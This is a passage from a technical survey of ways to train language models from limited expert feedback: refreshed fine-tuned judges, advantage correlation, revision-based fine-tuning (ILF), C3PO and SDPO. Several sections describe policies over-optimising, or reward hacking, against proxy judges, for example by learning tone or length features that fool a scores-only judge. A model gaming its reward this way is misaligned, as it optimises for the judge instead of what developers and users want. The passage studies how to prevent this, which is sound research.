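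Ye and Benton's loop can avoid the small returns to extra expert data that the square-root law seems to imply. The law applies to a single batch of comparisons and a fixed starting policy, whereas each refresh in the loop collects judgements about a policy that has already improved. Under the law, one batch of 9,000 comparisons supports a gain proportional to 3.0, while three batches of 3,000 support 2.8 each, or 8.5 in total if the gains simply add up. This total is a best case, because it requires each new policy's answers to vary in quality as much as the original policy's did.

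Critiques may also teach a judge more than the model allows. If an expert writes that a plan lacks a control experiment, a judge can apply that criticism to plans the expert has never seen. The model leaves this out because it assumes independent rewards, so learning that one answer is bad gives no information about any other.

### Stories, research plans and a simulated expert

Ye and Benton tested the loop on two tasks. In one, Qwen3-8B wrote stories of about 1,000 words. Claude Opus 4.1 acted as the expert, with instructions to value coherence and technique, dislike clichés and explicit philosophical musing, and have no preference about a story's ideas. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the research plans described earlier, and Claude Opus 4.5 was the expert. Each plan had to be detailed enough to carry out without further design decisions and short enough for one researcher to finish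 in about a week.

Each expert wrote a detailed critique, reasoned about the score, and then gave a number from 0 to 100. For research plans, 0 meant the work of an uninformed outsider, 50 the work of a median alignment researcher, and 100 the work of a world-class one.

The benchmark for both tasks was direct training on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 of them. The performance gap recovered measures how much of that improvement a cheaper method achieves:

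$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{R_{\text{method}} - R_{\text{start}}}{R_{\text{direct}} - R_{\text{start}}}$$

If the starting policy scores 40, direct training reaches 60 and a substitute judge reaches 56, the judge has recovered 80% of the gap.

The table gives the results. Fine-tuned judges started with a large batch of expert judgements and received a smaller one at each refresh.

| What the judge received | Judgements, stories | Gap recovered, stories | Judgements, plans | Gap recovered, plans |
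|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (unmodified proxy) | 0 | 8% | 0 | 39% |
| Rubric or graded examples in its prompt | 50 times fewer than direct training | Up to 35% | 30 times fewer than direct training | Up to 35% |
| Fine-tuning on full critiques and scores, heavy | 20,000, then 10,000 per refresh | 100% | 6,000, then 3,000 per refresh | 100% |
| Same, light | 9,000, then 4,500 per refresh | About 80% | 3,000, then 1,500 per refresh | 100% |
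| Same, ultra-light | 3,000, then 1,500 per refresh | About 80% | – | – |
| Fine-tuning on critiques without scores | 3,000, then 1,500 per refresh | About 80% | – | – |
| Fine-tuning on scores without critiques | 20,000, then 10,000 per refresh | Over-optimised within 200 steps of each refresh | – | – |

Fine-tuning closed the whole gap on research plans with about a tenth of the expert judgements. If each judgement took a human an hour, the cost would fall from $10 million to about $1 million.

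### Guidance in the judge's prompt

A model wrote a rubric by comparing how the expert and the weaker judge had graded the same outputs. It read the full reasoning of both, looked for what the weaker judge had missed or weighed wrongly, and turned its findings into a complete grading prompt. Its instructions stressed relative differences between stories, because adding the same amount to every score in a group has no effect on GRPO. The alternative was few-shot prompting, which puts examples of the expert's grading in the judge's prompt.

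Both methods helped on stories, where the unmodified proxy was nearly useless. On research plans, they generally did no better than the unmodified proxy. Ye and Benton suggest that more intelligent models may benefit less from explicit instructions about grading. Haiku's policy also over-optimised more suddenly, and updating the rubric or the examples often failed to make the judge agree with the expert again.

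A prompt can describe what a judge should look for, but the judge must still be able to recognise it in a new plan. For example, telling a judge to penalise confounded experiments doesn't help if it can't identify a confound. Fine-tuning trains the judge on thousands of examples, which may explain why it worked when better instructions didn't.

### Fine-tuning on full critiques

The main version of fine-tuning uses ordinary supervised learning to train the judge to reproduce every token of the expert's response, including the critique, the reasoning about the score and the score itself. After training, the judge writes its own critique of each rollout before scoring it.

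Training the story judge on a small number of examples lowered its agreement with the expert. Agreement rose with more examples, but the judge needed somewhere between a thousand and ten thousand, with several passes over them, to become clearly better than the unmodified proxy. Ye and Benton therefore recommend a large first batch. Anyone with only a few hundred expert critiques may do better with a rubric.

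Once trained, the judge does most of the grading. In the story task, each update used eight prompts with eight rollouts each, so 500 updates required 32,000 stories. With 1,500 expert judgements per refresh, the judge graded about 21 stories for every one the expert read. The refreshes would also be practical for human experts, who could grade each batch in parallel. Sixty-four people spending an hour on each item would finish 1,500 in about three working days.

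The lighter schedules stopped at around 80% on stories mainly because training became unstable in later rounds. Ye and Benton used the same reinforcement learning settings for every schedule, and think that tuning them might have prevented the instability. The gap between 80% and 100% may therefore not be due to using fewer judgements.

They also ran each method with only one or two random seeds, and runs with identical data sometimes differed considerably. The gap between about 35% for prompts and 80% or more for fine-tuning is too large for this variation to explain. But we can't tell from these results whether the light schedule was really no better than the ultra-light one.

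### Critiques without scores

An expert may find it easier to explain what is wrong with a plan than to decide whether it deserves a score of 62 or 67. Ye and Benton tested whether a judge could be trained on the explanation alone. They put the expert's critique in the judge's prompt and had the judge write its own grading and score. They then discarded gradings that mentioned the critique and fine-tuned the judge on the rest, which is a form of context distillation.

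The resulting judge recovered about 80% of the gap, as did a judge trained the same way with the expert's reasoning and scores added. Both matched the judge fine-tuned directly on the same number of full expert responses. The expert's scores therefore added nothing measurable beyond her critiques, and a developer could reasonably stop asking for them.

The method may work partly because the judge learns from text in its own style. The judge can also write several gradings from one critique, which gives it more examples from each judgement. Ye and Benton used up to three gradings per story and three passes over the data, so the judge could learn from each critique up to nine times. The ultra-light schedule matched this with nine passes over the expert's original responses.

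Counting judgements understates how much expert time written critiques take. A language model writes a detailed critique in seconds, but a person who has spent an hour reading a plan may need another hour to write down everything she noticed. If critiques take twice as long as scores, a twentyfold reduction in judgements is only a tenfold reduction in hours. Nobody has shown that the short notes a busy expert would write work as well as the simulated expert's long reports.

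### Why scores without critiques failed

The scores-only judge had 20,000 judgements in its first batch, almost seven times as many as the ultra-light judge had. It used an extra output layer to predict the expert's score without writing a critique. The policy over-optimised against it within 200 steps of each update.

Each refresh sharply improved the judge's agreement with the expert on the current policy's stories, but agreement collapsed again after a few hundred steps. The judge seems to have learned features that predicted high scores in the latest batch, such as a certain tone or length, but stopped doing so once the policy learned to produce them. A critique gives the reason for a score, so a judge trained on critiques has to connect the score to something in the story.

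Critiques also give the judge far more information about the expert's standards than scores do, even though much of their text is redundant. At 6.7 bits each, 20,000 scores carry at most 134,000 bits, or about 17 kilobytes. If each critique runs to 500 words, 3,000 critiques come to 1.5 million words.

The experiment doesn't show that the critiques alone made the difference, because the scores-only judge also had to give its number without first reasoning in writing. Written reasoning may itself make a judge harder to fool. Researchers could separate the two explanations by training a judge to write its own critiques while rewarding it only for matching the expert's scores.

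### Advantage correlation

A developer would like to know whether a judge is good enough before spending compute on reinforcement learning. Ye and Benton use the advantage correlation, which compares how the expert and the proxy rank rollouts for the same prompt. They calculate the correlation between the two sets of advantages for each prompt, then average over prompts:

$$\rho = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{\mathbb{E}_y[A_{\text{exp}}\,A_{\text{pr}} \mid x]}{\sigma[A_{\text{exp}} \mid x]\;\sigma[A_{\text{pr}} \mid x]}\right]$$

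Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is a rollout, and $A_{\text{exp}}$ and $A_{\text{pr}}$ are the advantages according to the expert and the proxy, each measured relative to the group's mean.

Suppose the policy writes four plans.

| Plan | Expert's advantage | Proxy's advantage | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +10 | +2 | 20 |
| B | −2 | +1 | −2 |
| C | +2 | −1 | −2 |
| D | −10 | −2 | 20 |

The products add up to 36. The squared advantages add up to 208 for the expert and 10 for the proxy, so the correlation is $36/\sqrt{208 \times 10} = 0.79$. The proxy puts B and C in the wrong order, but this lowers the correlation only a little because the expert sees only a small difference between them. If the proxy also swapped A and D, the correlation would be −0.96.

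The measure excludes differences between prompts. A proxy and the expert might both give high scores to every story about the sea and low scores to every story about an office. Their raw scores would correlate, but that correlation would be useless in training, which compares stories written for the same prompt.

The products in the table also predict the effect of a small training step. Suppose each of the four plans has a probability of 25%, and the step changes each probability by 1% of its value for each point of proxy advantage. Plan A rises to 25.5%, B rises to 25.25%, C falls to 24.75% and D falls to 24.5%. The expert's expected score rises by $0.25 \times 0.01 \times 36 = 0.09$ points. In general, the predicted change is proportional to the average product of the expert's reward and the proxy's advantage, so it is positive for any prompt where the correlation is positive.

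### When agreement doesn't lead to improvement

The expert score can fall even when the average correlation is positive, because the average treats all prompts as equally important. Suppose a batch has three prompts with two plans each. On two prompts, the expert scores the plans 2 points apart, and the proxy ranks them correctly. On the third, the expert scores them 20 points apart, and the proxy ranks them in the wrong order. The correlations are +1, +1 and −1, so the average is +0.33. But GRPO rescales the proxy's scores within each group, so it gives equal weight to all three prompts, and the loss on the third is five times the combined gain on the other two.

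Even a correct prediction for one small training step is weak evidence about the effect of hundreds of steps. The judge's agreement with the expert is measured on rollouts the policy already writes, and training makes other kinds of text more likely. Ye and Benton found that agreement fell during training, and fell faster for judges that were easier to exploit.

They also compared the predicted path of the expert's score with its actual path in the story task. The predicted change was nearly always positive, even while the score was dropping. Around step 560 the predicted change was negative, but much smaller than the actual decline. Ye and Benton think the reason may be that writing usually improves gradually but can get worse suddenly. Within a few updates, a policy can start to ramble, contradict itself or invent facts, and the expert's score then collapses.

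The correlation is therefore most useful for choosing between judges built in similar ways, such as two rubrics. Even this comparison takes about 1,000 judged outputs. The standard error of a correlation near 0.3 is roughly 0.09 with 100 independent outputs and 0.03 with 1,000, so a smaller sample can't reliably distinguish a judge at 0.3 from one at 0.4. A developer can save expert time by testing the old judge on each fresh batch before training the new judge on it.

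The method in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) keeps the proxy fixed and trains the policy to withstand the proxy's errors, for a given correlation between the proxy and the true reward. This avoids updating the judge, but someone still has to estimate the correlation, which takes expert judgements when only experts can judge the task.

### Fresh outputs and larger batches

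A refreshed judge has seen more expert judgements than the original, so its advantage could come just from having more data. Ye and Benton have some evidence against this. They trained a new policy from scratch against each round's story judge, held fixed. Judges from the second and third rounds recovered the full gap, but the judge from the first round, which had seen only the starting model's stories, did not.

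All the judges agreed with the expert about equally well on stories close to the starting policy's. The later judges maintained that agreement after several hundred training steps, when the stories had changed. The fresh stories seem to have taught them about the particular mistakes that policies make under training. If the extra data had made them better judges in general, they should also have agreed with the expert more on the early stories.

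This also means a developer can reuse a refreshed judge. If a training run fails or the settings turn out to be wrong, a second run can start from the original model and use the final judge, without further expert judgements.

The evidence from research plans is weaker. Further rounds of fine-tuning often failed to improve the judge's agreement with the expert on that task, even though the method recovered the whole gap. The large first batch may account for most of the gain.

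In Ye and Benton's loop, the policy finds the judge's mistakes as a side effect of trying to score well. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) sets out a loop that searches for them deliberately. The policy acts as an adversary and looks for the judge's biggest error, people give feedback on what it found, and the developer retrains the judge on all the feedback so far. This should use expert time well if ordinary training would also reach those errors, but the adversary might instead fill the expert's queue with bizarre outputs that no ordinarily trained policy would produce.

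### Which outputs the expert should critique

Ye and Benton also tried using variance or disagreement in the grades to choose the outputs the judge would learn most from, but neither helped. By contrast, Google DeepMind, in the experiment described earlier, got large gains from asking about the pairs on which an ensemble of reward estimates disagreed most.

One likely reason for the difference is how the two studies measured uncertainty. A language model's grades can vary because it words its critique differently each time, even when more training wouldn't change its average grade. Asghari and colleagues built their ensemble to show where the reward model lacked data, and trained it continuously on the incoming choices.

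Their experiment also had far more rounds of selection, about 313 for 20,000 choices, whereas Ye and Benton asked for thousands of judgements at a time. If a judge's predictions are uncertain for stories with unreliable narrators, it may select hundreds of these stories for the same batch, even though training on the first few dozen critiques would have provided most of the benefit.

Random selection wastes less of an expert's time when she writes critiques than when she compares answers. Deliberate selection helps with comparisons by avoiding pairs of nearly identical answers. But in a critique, she can point out several specific strengths and weaknesses of almost any story, even when the judge could have guessed the score.

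Neither study tested these explanations, and Oh and colleagues also found no reliable benefit from selecting comparisons. A random sample seems a sensible default for a project that collects critiques in a few large batches. It also gives an unbiased estimate of how well the current judge agrees with the expert, which a sample of difficult cases can't do.

### Would a human expert give the same results?

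The simulated experts followed one fixed prompt, but a real project would usually need several experts with different tastes. If one researcher values ambition and another values caution, a judge trained on both may learn an average that neither would endorse, or may need more critiques to learn when each matters. Ye and Benton note that their simulated expert's critiques and scores varied quite a lot, but they still call the simulated expert a simplification of real expert preferences.

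A language model may also be easier than a scientist for another language model to imitate. Its critiques are thorough, consistently organised and entirely in words, whereas a scientist's assessment may depend on experience that she can't describe. Each human critique could still be more valuable if it contains knowledge that the judge lacks.

The study covers only two tasks, both with answers of about 1,000 words, and the judge's input included everything the expert saw. Judging a legal memo might require searching case law, and judging a change to a codebase might require running the program. Fine-tuning on the expert's final critique would train the judge on her conclusions, but not on how to gather the evidence behind them.

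### When cheap judgements reduce the need for expert ones

A developer may already have many judgements from less qualified people. *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?* (Zhu, De Souza and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which such proxy data lets a model learn from fewer expert judgements. In the paper's example, an experienced doctor has written a few prescriptions and student doctors have written many. Training on all of them together would mostly teach the model to prescribe like a student, because students wrote most of the prescriptions.

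The paper gives four conditions that are jointly sufficient for the cheap data to help:

- The student and the experienced doctor draw the same distinctions. If one of them would treat two patients alike, so would the other, though they may choose different treatments.
- The student's repertoire is wide enough. Every pattern of advice that the experienced doctor would give is one that the student gives to some patient, perhaps the wrong one.
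- A small number of dimensions, $D$, is enough to describe the student's patterns of advice.
- Small differences in the student's advice never correspond to very large differences in the experienced doctor's advice.

In the example, two patients in their twenties report morning headaches. The student blames stress and prescribes painkillers for both. The experienced doctor recognises that a headache after lying down could be serious and orders blood tests for both. The student chooses the wrong treatment but correctly groups the two cases together, so the model only has to learn how to convert the student's answer into the experienced doctor's.

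Zhu and colleagues turn this into a two-stage training method. The model first learns from the cheap data how to represent prompts and how to turn those representations into answers. The developer then freezes the parts of the model that do these two jobs and trains only a small adapter between them on the expert data. The adapter changes which answer goes with which kind of prompt.

The cheap data helps by reducing the number of dimensions, $D$, that the expert data has to cover. For an error of $\epsilon$, the number of expert samples in the bound grows roughly as $(1/\epsilon)^{D+2}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. Without the cheap data, $D'$ replaces $D$ in the exponent, where $D'$ is the much larger dimension of a general-purpose representation of the prompt. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, $D = 3$ and $D' = 10$, the two expressions are 100,000 and a trillion.

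These numbers are useful for comparison but not for planning a budget. Both bounds give a sufficient number of samples, but neither proves that fewer would fail. The analysis also assumes that the model has already learned the shared parts perfectly from the cheap data.

The requirement to draw the same distinctions is the most useful in practice. If crowd workers give the same answer to two legal questions that a lawyer would answer differently, an adapter that takes only the workers' answer as input cannot recover the lawyer's two answers, however much expert data it has. In slides for the conference version, Zhu and colleagues list three conditions instead of four because the limit on how far the expert's answers can differ already rules this case out.

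Before paying for a large proxy dataset, a developer can look for such cases by showing an expert pairs of prompts that the cheaper raters treated alike and asking whether she would treat them alike too. Ye and Benton's method is less restricted because they fine-tuned all of the judge's weights in the story task, so the judge could learn distinctions it had previously missed. That flexibility may also be why the judge needed thousands of critiques before it improved.

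## Fine-tuning on answers revised after written feedback

The judge in Ye and Benton's story task needed thousands of critiques before it improved. A developer with only a hundred can use them more directly, by having a model rewrite each criticised answer and training the policy on the rewritten version. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), by Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues, introduced this idea for summaries. Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, extended it to computer code under the name Imitation learning from Language Feedback (ILF). It has five steps:

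1. The policy answers a prompt.
2. A person writes what is wrong with the answer and how to fix it.
3. A model, here called the reviser, reads the prompt, the answer and the comment, and writes several revised answers.
4. A program or a model selects the best revision.
5. The developer fine-tunes the policy to produce that revision from the prompt alone.

The last step leaves out the first answer and the comment, so the policy has to learn to write the improved version on the first attempt.

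One example in the paper asks for a Python function that adds the three lowest positive numbers in a list. The faulty program sorts the list and adds the first three numbers. It correctly gives 37 for the sample list in the prompt (10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 and 7), but for −5, 0, 1, 2 and 3 it would give −4 instead of 6. The comment points out that the program finds the smallest numbers rather than the smallest positive ones, and needs to disregard negatives and zero. The revision adds one line that removes zero and negative numbers. A verdict of "fail" would have left the model to find the missing line by trial and error.

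### Seventy-eight corrected programs

Chen and colleagues tested the method on MBPP, a collection of 974 short Python tasks. They used CodeGen-Mono, a model with 6.1 billion weights, to write 30 programs for each task, and on about 321 tasks none of the programs worked. For these tasks, paid annotators picked a failed program that seemed easy to fix, wrote a comment on it and corrected it themselves. After quality checks, the researchers kept 195 of the programs, each with its comment and correction.

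Given a comment and one worked example, CodeGen-Mono initially repaired the program in only 2% of attempts. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of it on the comments and human corrections for 44 tasks, which raised the rate to 19%. The fine-tuned copy then wrote 30 revisions for each of 128 other tasks, and at least one revision passed the tests on 78 of them. The researchers trained the policy only on one passing revision for each of these 78 tasks.

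The table shows how the policy did on 100 test tasks after fine-tuning on different programs.

| Training programs | Solved in one attempt | Solved within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 59% |
| MBPP's own reference solutions | 22% | 63% |
| Human corrections | 33% | 68% |
| Revisions by the fine-tuned reviser | 36% | 68% |
| Revisions by GPT-3.5 | 34% | 68% |
| Revisions by GPT-4 | 32% | 65% |
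| Comments and revisions both by InstructGPT | 25% | 59% |

The revisions worked about as well as human corrections and better than the reference solutions. Human corrections and the three revisers that used human comments differed by a few points, which could be chance with only 100 test tasks.

The reference solutions worked poorly as training data even though they were correct. Chen and colleagues suggest that they were too unlike the model's own code. Before fine-tuning, the model assigned very low probability to more of the reference solutions than of the revisions. A revision keeps most of what the model wrote and changes the faulty part, so training has to adjust the weights less. Goel and colleagues' small model also got worse when it was trained to imitate text from another source.

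InstructGPT's comments were worse than human ones. In a sample of 50 InstructGPT comments, 14% stated that the program needed no correction and 8% were irrelevant. Human comments addressed 1.8 bugs on average, compared with 1.1 for InstructGPT's. But InstructGPT dates from 2022, and the researchers expected the gap to narrow as models improved.

They count 122 human comments behind the 36% result, of which 44 trained the reviser and 78 led to usable revisions. This leaves out 50 comments on tasks where every revision failed, so the full number is 172. Annotators took 27 minutes on average to write a comment and a correction, at a cost of $23, so 172 of each would take about 77 hours and cost about $4,000. Comments alone would be cheaper, and only the 44 tasks used to train the reviser needed human corrections.

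Automated tests judged far more programs than people did. They checked 29,220 programs to find the tasks the model couldn't solve, and then 3,840 revisions to find 78 good ones. If an expert had to read every revision, she would make 22 judgements for each comment she wrote. We therefore can't infer that 172 comments would be enough for research plans or legal memos, which have no such tests.

### Five thousand comments on summaries

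The summarisation experiment is closer to that situation, because no program can tell whether a summary is good. Annotators read Reddit posts, each with a summary by FeedME, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. They wrote comments, about 20 tokens long on average, on each summary's most important shortcoming. FeedME then wrote five revisions of each summary.

FeedME also selected the revision, by answering whether each new summary incorporated the comment. A summary's score was the probability FeedME gave to "yes" as a share of the total for "yes" and "no", averaged over five wordings of the question. Human evaluators preferred the selected revision to a random one 56% of the time, with a margin of 3 points. Picking the longest revision did better, at 65%. Most of the comments (77%) were about missing information, which a longer summary was probably more likely to include.

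A weak selector matters because supervised fine-tuning makes every training answer more probable, whether it is good or bad. In the code experiment, only 19% of the revisions passed the tests. If the researchers had picked revisions at random, about four in five training programs would have been wrong. An expert could check the selected revisions, but each check would require another judgement from her.

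The researchers fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion weights, on 5,000 selected revisions. Evaluators preferred its summaries to human-written ones 31.3% of the time. The figure was 28.9% after fine-tuning on 5,000 human-written summaries and 27.3% after fine-tuning on FeedME's unrevised summaries, each with a margin of error of 1.7 points. Using the 5,000 comments therefore raised the preference rate by about four points over fine-tuning on unrevised summaries. In a second evaluation, the lead over fine-tuning on human-written summaries shrank to 0.6 points, well within the margin of error.

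With 100 comments, the method did no better than fine-tuning on unrevised summaries, and worse than FeedME. In the 2022 study, 100 comments had been enough to beat FeedME. The researchers wrote those comments themselves and often stated what the new summary should include, whereas the later comments came from many hired annotators and were more varied. That may explain the difference. If so, it is encouraging for projects with a few real experts, whose comments could supply content that the model lacks.

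Chen and colleagues also collected a comparison of two summaries for each post and trained a reward model on the 5,000 choices. When FeedME wrote 64 summaries and the reward model picked one, evaluators preferred the result to a human-written summary 45.1% of the time. The model fine-tuned on revisions reached 36.0% without the reward model. When the reward model picked from 64 of the fine-tuned model's summaries, the rate was 50.8%, about as good as the human writers. The comments and the comparisons evidently provided different information. However, picking from 64 summaries requires generating 64 times as much text every time someone uses the model.

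### A target distribution and a capable reviser

Chen and colleagues justify the method as a way to bring the policy closer to a target distribution. For a task $t$, the target gives an answer $x_1$ a probability that grows exponentially with its reward $R$:

$$\pi^*_t(x_1) \propto \exp\left(\beta R(x_1,t)\right)$$

A larger $\beta$ concentrates the target on the best answers. If only two answers are possible, with rewards of 1 and 0.5, the target gives the better one a probability of 62% when $\beta$ is 1 and 99.3% when $\beta$ is 10. Training should minimise the average divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*_t \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, which is the same as supervised fine-tuning on answers drawn from the target.

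Nobody can draw answers from the target directly, so the method draws them from a substitute that combines the policy's first answer $x_0$, a person's comment $f$ and the reviser $\pi_\psi$:

$$q_t(x_1) = \sum_{x_0,f} \pi_\theta(x_0 \mid t)\; p(f \mid t,x_0)\; \pi_\psi(x_1 \mid t,x_0,f)$$

To make up for the substitution, each revision should count in proportion to $\pi^*_t/q_t$. If the reviser writes one of two equally good revisions four times as often as the other, each copy of the common one should get a quarter of the weight. The researchers can't calculate $q_t$, so they assume that it is roughly the same for every revision, on the grounds that human feedback is of high quality. With a large $\beta$, only the best revision $x_1^*$ for each task then matters, and the loss becomes

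$$L(\theta) \approx -\mathbb{E}_t\left[\log \pi_\theta(x_1^* \mid t)\right]$$

This is supervised fine-tuning on the best revisions, as in step 5. The derivation gives the method's target, but not how many comments the method needs. The method also depends on a reviser that can turn a comment into a much better answer, because if none of the revisions is good, even the best one is far from the target.

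Early models often failed at this. The 2022 study gave GPT-3 models a sentence with up to ten offensive words and told them to remove up to three specific ones. All but the largest models, which had 175 billion weights, almost always failed. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) reports the same result. The code experiment shows that a much smaller model can learn to use comments, though its revisions passed the tests less often when a comment covered more bugs. An expert with several objections might therefore get better revisions by having the reviser address them one at a time.

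Following an instruction is also easier than knowing what to write. If a doctor comments that a dose is unsafe for a patient with kidney disease, the reviser can fix the answer only if it knows a safe dose or the comment states one.

Developers can also use the reviser directly to improve answers. Jin, Mehri and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Efficient Alignment of Large Language Models with Human Feedback Through Natural Language*, trained Falcon-40B on at most 1,000 human critiques and revisions, then had it criticise and revise other models' answers. Its revisions of ChatGPT's answers beat the originals 56.6% of the time after one round and 65.9% after five. This method uses existing human comments to improve new answers, but each round of revision adds compute to every question.

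### The price of a comment

In the summarisation experiment, annotators took 61.5 seconds on average to choose between two summaries and 182.5 seconds to write a comment. At those speeds, 5,000 choices take 85 hours and 5,000 comments take 253 hours. Writing an ideal summary from scratch took 195.5 seconds, only 7% longer than writing a comment.

Comments should compare better with expert-written answers on longer work, because a research plan takes much longer to write than to criticise. Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* argues that when rollouts are expensive, richer feedback adds little to the cost relative to the rollouts it saves. The same reasoning applies when reading takes up most of the expert's time. If she spends an hour reading a plan and five minutes writing down its worst flaw, the comment adds about 8% to her time.

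However, this method produces only one training answer from each comment, whereas a critique used to train a judge can affect the grades of many later rollouts.

Comments on a model's latest answers may be slightly more useful than comments on its early ones. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a model on summaries revised using 100 comments, then collected 100 more comments on that model's own summaries. The model trained on both sets beat one trained on 200 comments on the original summaries 53.2% of the time, give or take 1.9 points. They also warn that continued fine-tuning may occasionally make a model forget earlier feedback.

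### Learning from very little data

*Sample-Efficient Parametric Learning from Natural Language*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, reduces the procedure to a simple form of context distillation. The model writes an answer with the feedback or instruction in its prompt, and the developer then fine-tunes the model on that answer. On factual and stylistic tasks with extremely little data, models trained this way could outperform both ordinary supervised fine-tuning and models that still had the feedback in their prompts, even without the feedback in their own. In preliminary tests, however, the models had trouble when pieces of feedback accumulated, and they became worse at following rules they had learned earlier.

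A trained model can beat the prompted model that wrote its training answers, and *SIEVE* (Asawa, Dimakis and Zaharia, 2026) describes one way this could happen. The method splits a long set of written rules into separate items and has a model invent questions. When the model writes each training answer, it sees only the items that apply to that question, and it writes better answers this way than with every rule in its prompt. The trained model, with no rules in its prompt, roughly matched or exceeded the untrained model with all of them.

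Asawa and colleagues needed only three example questions per task, but that count excludes the rules, which ran to about 20,000 tokens for a task on basketball trades. The method also uses a great deal of compute in place of human examples. It used up to 16,000 invented questions, and in a shopping task with 30 discount rules, checking every rule against every question would take 480,000 yes-or-no decisions by a model.

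### When one comment changes too much

Experts who comment on one answer rarely say where else the comment applies. If an expert objects that a plan has no control experiment, the policy might learn to add one only to plans on the same topic, or it might also add controls to literature reviews, which don't need them.

In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) measured how far the effects of written comments spread. They applied 100 comments to Mistral-7B one at a time, half written by themselves and half by GPT-4. One comment was an instruction to answer specific Python coding questions with only a code snippet. It applies to a request for a queue in Python, but not to a question about whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing.

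For each comment, GPT-4 wrote prompts to which it applied and similar-looking prompts to which it didn't. Unrelated prompts came from an existing dataset. The researchers compared the adapted model's answers with the original's, using GPT-4 as the judge for most comments and simple rules for the rest. The first column below shows how much better the adapted model followed the comment where it applied, on a scale from −1 to 1. The second shows how much its behaviour changed where it should have stayed the same, on a scale from 0 to 1.

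| Method | Improvement where the comment applies | Change where it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Comment in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Same, with reasoning first about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Fine-tuning on revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Same, plus original answers to other prompts | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| DPO, revised answer preferred to original | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

After fine-tuning on revised answers, the model followed the comment less well than when the comment was in the prompt. Its behaviour also changed on prompts where the comment didn't apply, by more than half as much as on prompts where it did. Adding examples of unchanged behaviour halved this unwanted change but also made the model follow the comment less where it did apply.

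C3PO, the researchers' own method, combines the two kinds of data in a different way:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\text{applies}) + \lambda_1 L_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\text{unrelated}) + \lambda_2 L_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\text{similar-looking})$$

The first term trains the model to prefer its revised answer to its original one. The other two, weighted by $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, are supervised fine-tuning on the model's original answers, which keeps its behaviour the same where the feedback doesn't apply. A person writes one sentence, and models generate the rest of the data, including answers to 1,920 prompts where nothing should change. This takes the expert hardly any more time, but GPT-4 has to work out where her comment applies. It can do that for a remark about code snippets, but we don't yet know whether it could for a specialist's objection to an experimental design.

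Stephan and colleagues also combined pairs of comments by training a separate adapter for each comment and adding the two adapters' weights together. Across ten pairs, the combined models followed both comments almost as well as models trained on one, with no increase in unwanted change. Adding adapters might avoid some of the forgetting seen when a model learns comments in sequence, but the experiment combined only two comments at a time, and an expert might write hundreds.

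Their analysis links a written comment to a numerical reward. Let $\pi_-$ be the original model and $\pi_+$ the model that revises its answers in line with the comment. A preference for the second model's answers over the first's is consistent with the Bradley-Terry formula if the reward is

$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_+(y \mid x)}{\pi_-(y \mid x)}$$

An answer's reward therefore depends on how much more probable the comment makes it. If the comment raises the probability of a bare code snippet from 3% to 30%, the snippet's reward is 2.3. An answer whose probability stays the same gets zero, and one that becomes less probable gets a negative reward. The comment can be used to reward or penalise any answer to the prompt, including the original, so what the policy already wrote can be re-scored instead of rewritten.

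## Letting a model that has read the feedback teach itself

A developer can also measure how a comment changes the probability of each token, which shows where in the answer the comment applies. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, turned this into a training method called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO):

1. The policy answers a prompt.
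2. A program, a model or a person gives feedback on the answer.
3. The developer puts the feedback in the prompt, and the same model recalculates the probability of each token in its original answer.
4. Training moves the policy, which doesn't have the feedback in its prompt, towards the recalculated probabilities.

The self-teacher is the model with the feedback in its prompt. It only re-scores existing text, so nobody has to choose among revised answers, which fine-tuning on revisions requires. Re-scoring is also much faster than generating text, so the method takes only slightly more compute than GRPO.

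### A value for every token

SDPO minimises the divergence between the policy and the self-teacher at each position in the answer:

$$L(\theta) = \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \text{stopgrad}\left[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\right]\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $f$ is the feedback and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$. The dot stands for every possible next token. The stopgrad operator makes training treat the self-teacher's probabilities as fixed. Without it, training could also reduce the loss by making the self-teacher ignore the feedback.

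The resulting update has the same form as a policy gradient, with a separate advantage for each possible token $\hat{y}_t$:

$$A_t(\hat{y}_t) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(\hat{y}_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(\hat{y}_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Suppose a token has a probability of 0.60 before the model reads the feedback and 0.06 after. Its advantage is $\log 0.1 = -2.3$, so training makes it much less likely. A token that goes from 0.30 to 0.33 has an advantage of about +0.1, so training hardly changes its probability.

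GRPO would give both tokens the same value, such as −1 if half the answers in the group passed and this one failed. Unlike GRPO, SDPO can learn from a group in which every answer failed. It also assigns values to tokens that the policy could have written but didn't, so it can directly raise the probability of a better token.

In one published example, Qwen3-8B was asked to write a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. It wrote `list(range(1, n + 1))`, which includes n, and the feedback was "Don't include n." Python's `range` stops just before its second number, so the fix is to write `n` instead of `n + 1`. With the feedback in the prompt, the negative values were concentrated where the code went wrong, and most other tokens stayed close to zero, even though the model had not been shown a corrected function. The model's first answer was a natural reading of the request, so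 the feedback added a preference that was not in the original prompt.

### Results on code and science questions

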